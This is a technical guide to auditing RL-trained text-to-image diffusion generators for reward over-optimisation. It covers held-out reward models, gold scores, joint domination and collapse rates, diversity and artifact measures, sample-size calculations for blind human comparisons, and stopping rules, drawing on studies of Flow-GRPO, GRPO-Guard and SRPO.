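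### Fix the prompts, seeds and baseline

An audit needs validation prompts for choosing a checkpoint and separate test prompts for the final comparison. Suppose five checkpoints are all exactly as good as the original generator, so each has a true win rate of 50%. With 1,000 prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the highest of the five would average about 51.8% if their errors were independent. The bias from picking the highest is smaller in practice because checkpoints from one run make similar images. Measuring the chosen checkpoint on fresh test prompts removes this bias.

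New test prompts can still resemble the training prompts. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward. Of the 398 test prompts, 258 combined familiar objects in harder ways, and 140 named everyday objects that the reward's detector doesn't know. Training raised the share of correct images by 27 percentage points on the familiar objects and 26 on the new ones, so the gain wasn't limited to objects the detector could recognise. But all the prompts used GenEval's templates, so the test doesn't show whether the gain extends to freely written prompts.

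Both generators should use the same prompts and seeds, with several seeds per prompt. The original should also use its best settings. Bhatnagar tried four guidance scales for the original generator on separate prompts before the main test.

Best-of-n from the original generator is a useful second baseline. In Bhatnagar's study, a vision-language model picked one of 16 images from the original generator. People judged the picked image correct for 70.4% of prompts, and a single image from the trained generator correct for 75.9%. The trained generator's lead came from prompts that specified a position, such as one object left of another, where it was 37 points ahead. On the other 319 prompts, the picked image was 2 points ahead, which could be chance. Someone who rarely needs exact positions could therefore skip the training and use best-of-16 instead, which takes about 16 times as much computation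 per image.

### Keep some scores out of the training

The evaluation should include at least one reward model that played no part in training the generator and that differs from the training reward in backbone and dataset. ImageReward is therefore a better check than HPSv2 on a generator trained with PickScore, and a reasonable check on one trained with HPSv2. HPSv3 has a different backbone from all three, but it was trained partly on their data, so it may share some of their biases.

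Even a well-chosen held-out model can be wrong. The table shows scores that Chen and colleagues report for FLUX.1-dev before and after training on HPSv2.1 with two methods.

| Score | Original | Flow-GRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (training reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.296 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.533 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 5.888 | 6.614 |
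| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.302 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.623 |

An audit needs several held-out scores, including some that don't measure preference. Anyone relying on ImageReward alone would have chosen the wrong generator in two cases. After optimisation with Flow-GRPO, the generator's ImageReward score rose slightly, but its GenEval score fell sharply and it lost most of its range of styles. After optimisation with SRPO, the ImageReward score fell, but annotators in Shen and colleagues' study rated far more of the optimised generator's images excellent than the original's.

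Using a held-out score to choose a checkpoint also makes it less independent, so the final comparison should use a different score or, preferably, human judgements.

### Plot the scores by step

The next step is to score every saved checkpoint on the validation prompts and plot the training reward beside the held-out scores. Early in training they often rise together. The warning sign is a held-out score that levels off or falls while the training reward keeps rising.

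When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 [dev] on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. They compared checkpoints from steps 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 with the original model. Yang and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO on HPSv3 and DiT-Reward in separate runs. Reward hacking appeared at a similar stage in both, and they marked step 1,020 as a common threshold. These step numbers don't carry over to other projects, because the learning rate, batch size and reward all affect how fast a generator changes.

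It also helps to plot held-out scores against the training reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without a penalty for drifting from the original generator. At similar reward values, both showed similar reward hacking, so the penalty had mainly slowed it. Comparing the runs at equal numbers of training steps would make the penalised run look safer just because it had changed less. Training on several rewards reduced and delayed hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate after enough training.

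### GRPO-Guard and its gold score

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trace some over-optimisation to GRPO itself. GRPO compares how probable a denoising step is under the updated generator and under the version that made the image. It clips this ratio near 1, which is meant to stop the generator from moving too far towards any one high-scoring image. For a single number in the image, the logarithm of the ratio is

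log ratio = −d²/2 − d × ε,

where ε is the random noise added at that step and d is the change in the step's average result, divided by the size of the noise. The noise averages zero, so the logarithm averages −d²/2, which is never positive. The ratio therefore tends to fall below 1, and updates towards high-scoring images almost never reach the upper limit.

GRPO-Guard removes the −d²/2 term and puts the ratios from different denoising steps on a similar scale. It also evens out the steps' influence on training, which had varied about twentyfold. These changes make the limit work as intended, but they can't correct errors in the reward model, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

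To detect over-optimisation, they tracked PickScore while training on GenEval and on text rendering. They also built a "gold score" from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates images. They divide each score by the original generator's score and average the three results. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval, this gives

(0.236/0.293 + 0.85/1.06 + 3.05/3.31) / 3 = 0.84.

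| Training reward | Reward before and after Flow-GRPO | PickScore after Flow-GRPO | Gold score, Flow-GRPO | Gold score, with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 20.4 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Text rendering | 0.58 → 0.94 | 20.8 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

The gold score gives a useful warning when a generator is optimised for either of the first two rewards, which check objects and spelling and have little in common with preference models. PickScore also fell in both runs. Its drop from 21.5 to 20.4 in the GenEval run corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the original generator's image about 75% of the time.

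The PickScore run shows why the gold score can't replace human evaluation. The gold score rose to 1.16 even as bodies became distorted and different seeds produced nearly identical faces. The backbone that HPSv2 shares with PickScore can't fully explain the rise, because the ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores rose too. All three models score one image at a time, so none can detect faces that repeat across images.

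The formula also gives ImageReward too much influence. ImageReward rose from 1.06 to 1.40 in the PickScore run. The formula counts this as a 32% gain, which accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the gold score. But ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage is meaningless. Reporting the three changes separately would be clearer.

Wang and colleagues also had people compare 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks. People clearly preferred GRPO-Guard to the ordinary training method. This shows which method did less damage, but not whether either improved on the original generator. They describe no such comparison for the PickScore run, where it would have been most informative. The CVPR 2026 supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports a later experiment on the text task, in which a penalty for drift slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, and GRPO-Guard kept a higher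 gold score when both methods used the penalty.

### Joint Domination and Joint Collapse Rates

An average can rise because a few images improve a lot. Ba and colleagues, whose Pareto method trains on several rewards, propose two rates that count images instead. For K reward models:

- The Joint Domination Rate, JDR, is the share of images that score at least as high as the original generator's image on all K rewards and higher on at least one.
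- The Joint Collapse Rate, JCR, is the share for which the original generator's image dominates in the same way.

The table shows invented score changes for five prompts.

| Prompt | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 × 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +0.8 | Domination |
| 2 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 | Mixed |
| 3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Mixed |
| 4 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.2 | Mixed |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | Collapse |
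| Average | +0.80 | +0.14 | +0.08 | |

All three averages rise, but the JDR and the JCR are both 1/5, or 20%. Most of the apparent gain in ImageReward and HPSv2 comes from the first prompt.

Both rates are above zero even when the generator has not changed. If it makes new images and the rewards are unrelated, each rate averages 1/2^K for K rewards, which is 25% for two and 6.25% for four. Both rates are higher when the rewards tend to agree. Comparing two sets of images made by the original generator with different seeds gives the reference level for a particular group of rewards.

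The next table shows some of Ba and colleagues' results with four rewards: ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS.

| Training | JDR | JCR |
|---|---|---|
| ICT alone | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The Pareto method has the best rates, but about 80% of its images still have mixed results. It also started training with these four rewards. PickScore, which the method didn't use, rose only from 22.74 to 22.82, equivalent to a predicted 52% preference for the new images.

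Their headline result, a JDR of 48.0% on ICT and HP compared with 36.2% for training on HP alone, has a problem. They also report that training on HP alone raised the ICT score for 52.5% of images and the HP score for 90.3%. These two groups must overlap on at least

52.45 + 90.26 − 100 = 42.7%

of images. If the figures describe the same images, the published 36.2% is too low, and the Pareto method's lead is at most 5.3 points instead of 11.8.

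Ba and colleagues expect the JDR to reveal reward hacking because other rewards should fall when one is exploited. But in the GRPO-Guard study, PickScore and all three parts of the gold score rose on average while the images got visibly worse. A high JDR is therefore convincing only to the extent that the rewards are independent of each other.

### Why testing on the training reward shows little

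Testing a generator with the reward model it was trained on counts that model's errors as improvements. Xu and colleagues documented a case of this when they used three reward models to pick the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then compared the chosen images by ImageReward score and by human judgment.

| Selected by | Average ImageReward score | Human win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
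| Baseline, no selection | 0.11 | – |
| HPS | 0.63 | 67.2% |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2% |
| ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3% |

Selecting images with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score twice as much as selecting them with PickScore, but the human win rates differed by only about one percentage point.

A judge can have a similar bias to the model used for training or selection if both are the same kind of model. Bhatnagar used two automatic judges to compare best-of-16 with the generator trained on GenEval. One was detector-based and resembled the training reward, and the other was a vision-language model, like the model that picked the best of the 16 images.

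| | People | Detector | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 correct | 70.4% | 59.5% | 77.1% |
| Trained generator correct | 75.9% | 70.4% | 76.6% |
| Correct images accepted, best-of-16 | – | 78.9% | 95.0% |
| Correct images accepted, trained | – | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Wrong images accepted, best-of-16 | – | 13.6% | 34.7% |
| Wrong images accepted, trained | – | 9.4% | 18.8% |

When people judged the images, the trained generator led best-of-16 by 5.5 points. The detector put the lead at 10.8 points because it rejected more of the correct best-of-16 images. The vision-language model put best-of-16 ahead by 0.5 points because it accepted more of the wrong best-of-16 images. The picker had already filtered out images with mistakes that such models detect easily.

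A judge that is 90% accurate overall can still be biased towards one generator. An auditor can check for this by hand-labelling a sample of images from each generator and measuring the judge's errors on each sample separately.

### Measure variety, artifacts and faithfulness separately

Measuring variety requires many images. The benchmark for preference mode collapse by Chen and colleagues uses four measures:

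- for faces, the average similarity of face-recognition vectors over all pairs of images
- for styles, an estimate of how many paintings in a reference collection would be the closest match to some generated image, relative to the same estimate for real paintings
- for layouts, 1 minus the average overlap of object positions in images for the same prompt
- for photographic qualities, the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images, added together.

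Random changes in brightness would also raise the last measure, so a person needs to check that the images vary as the prompts ask. In a blind study, Chen and colleagues asked 20 evaluators which of five generators best showed the requested variety. For lighting and colour, the evaluators chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, the DanceGRPO version 10.3% and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%.

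General image-quality scores are poor at finding structural faults. On the 202 pairs of clean and faulty images that Hong and colleagues collected, MANIQA scored the clean image higher in only 80 and DeQA, another quality model, in 104. ArtifactReward did much better, but a generator trained on it needs to be checked some other way.

Some faults are easier to see when the new image is next to the original generator's. To detect unwanted photorealism, Ban and colleagues show a vision-language model the new and original images for the same prompt, in both orders. They first found this fault by examining 205 failures, and an audit should also include looking through the images that lose.

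Prompt faithfulness needs its own score, broken down by type of request, because a single average would have hidden the 37-point gain on position requests in Bhatnagar's study.

### Finish with blind human comparisons

In the final test, people see the prompt and one image from each generator, in random order and without labels. They choose the better image or declare a tie. Separate questions about appearance and faithfulness to the prompt help, because an overall choice can hide a loss in one of them. A grid of images from several seeds for each generator also lets people notice repeated faces and styles.

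For a win rate p from n independent pairs without ties, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The last column below gives the chance that a test would show a statistically significant difference if the true win rate were 60%.

| Pairs | Interval for a measured 60% | Chance of detecting a true 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 29% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | About half |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 81% |
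| 400 | 55% to 65% | 98% |

A 100-pair test can easily miss a useful improvement. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 pairs.

Bhatnagar's study shows how a small test can miss a difference. A planned human check of 80 prompts put best-of-16 1.3 points behind the trained generator, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. The check on all 398 prompts found the 5.5-point gap, and a repeat with new images found a gap of 6.5. In the larger check, people gave the two images different verdicts on only 96 prompts, and they judged the trained generator's image correct on 59 of those.

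Extra raters add less information than extra prompts. If five people judge each of 100 pairs and their votes have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 votes are worth about

500 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 227

independent ones. The interval should therefore come from resampling whole prompts, not individual votes.

### When to stop or go back

Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect images every 100 training steps. At step 200 it found oversaturated colours and vertical stripes, so they removed HPS from the rewards and returned to step 100. At step 600 it found blurred detail, so they removed CLIP and returned to step 500.

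Each GPT-4o check cost only $0.015, and the model agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. But if its errors were independent, eight checks would include at least one mistake more than half the time, so a person should confirm the result before training continues or returns to an earlier checkpoint.

Figures from Ba and colleagues suggest that average rewards can help reveal hacking if the prompt stays fixed, although the team argues that averages vary too much between prompts to do so. For one prompt with 50 images per checkpoint, the average CLIP score fell from 0.288 at step 100 to 0.267 at step 200, when experts first saw hacking, and to 0.220 at step 300. The first drop is about 2.4 standard errors, but it doesn't identify the reward responsible, which the experts said was HPS.

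A single small drop isn't enough reason to stop. If each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks will produce at least one about 40% of the time. Reasonable grounds for stopping are:

- A held-out preference score falls by more than two standard errors at two checkpoints in a row while the training reward rises.
- Faithfulness, variety or the rate of artifacts gets worse than a limit set before training.
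- Unrelated prompts start to produce the same face, colours or style, and a second look with new seeds confirms it.
- People prefer an earlier checkpoint in a blind comparison.

The version to return to is the last one that passed every check. It may be several checkpoints back, because damage can begin before it is measurable. Resuming with the same reward will probably cause the same fault, so the reward needs to change first. If no checkpoint beats the original generator in the final human test, the original is the one to keep.
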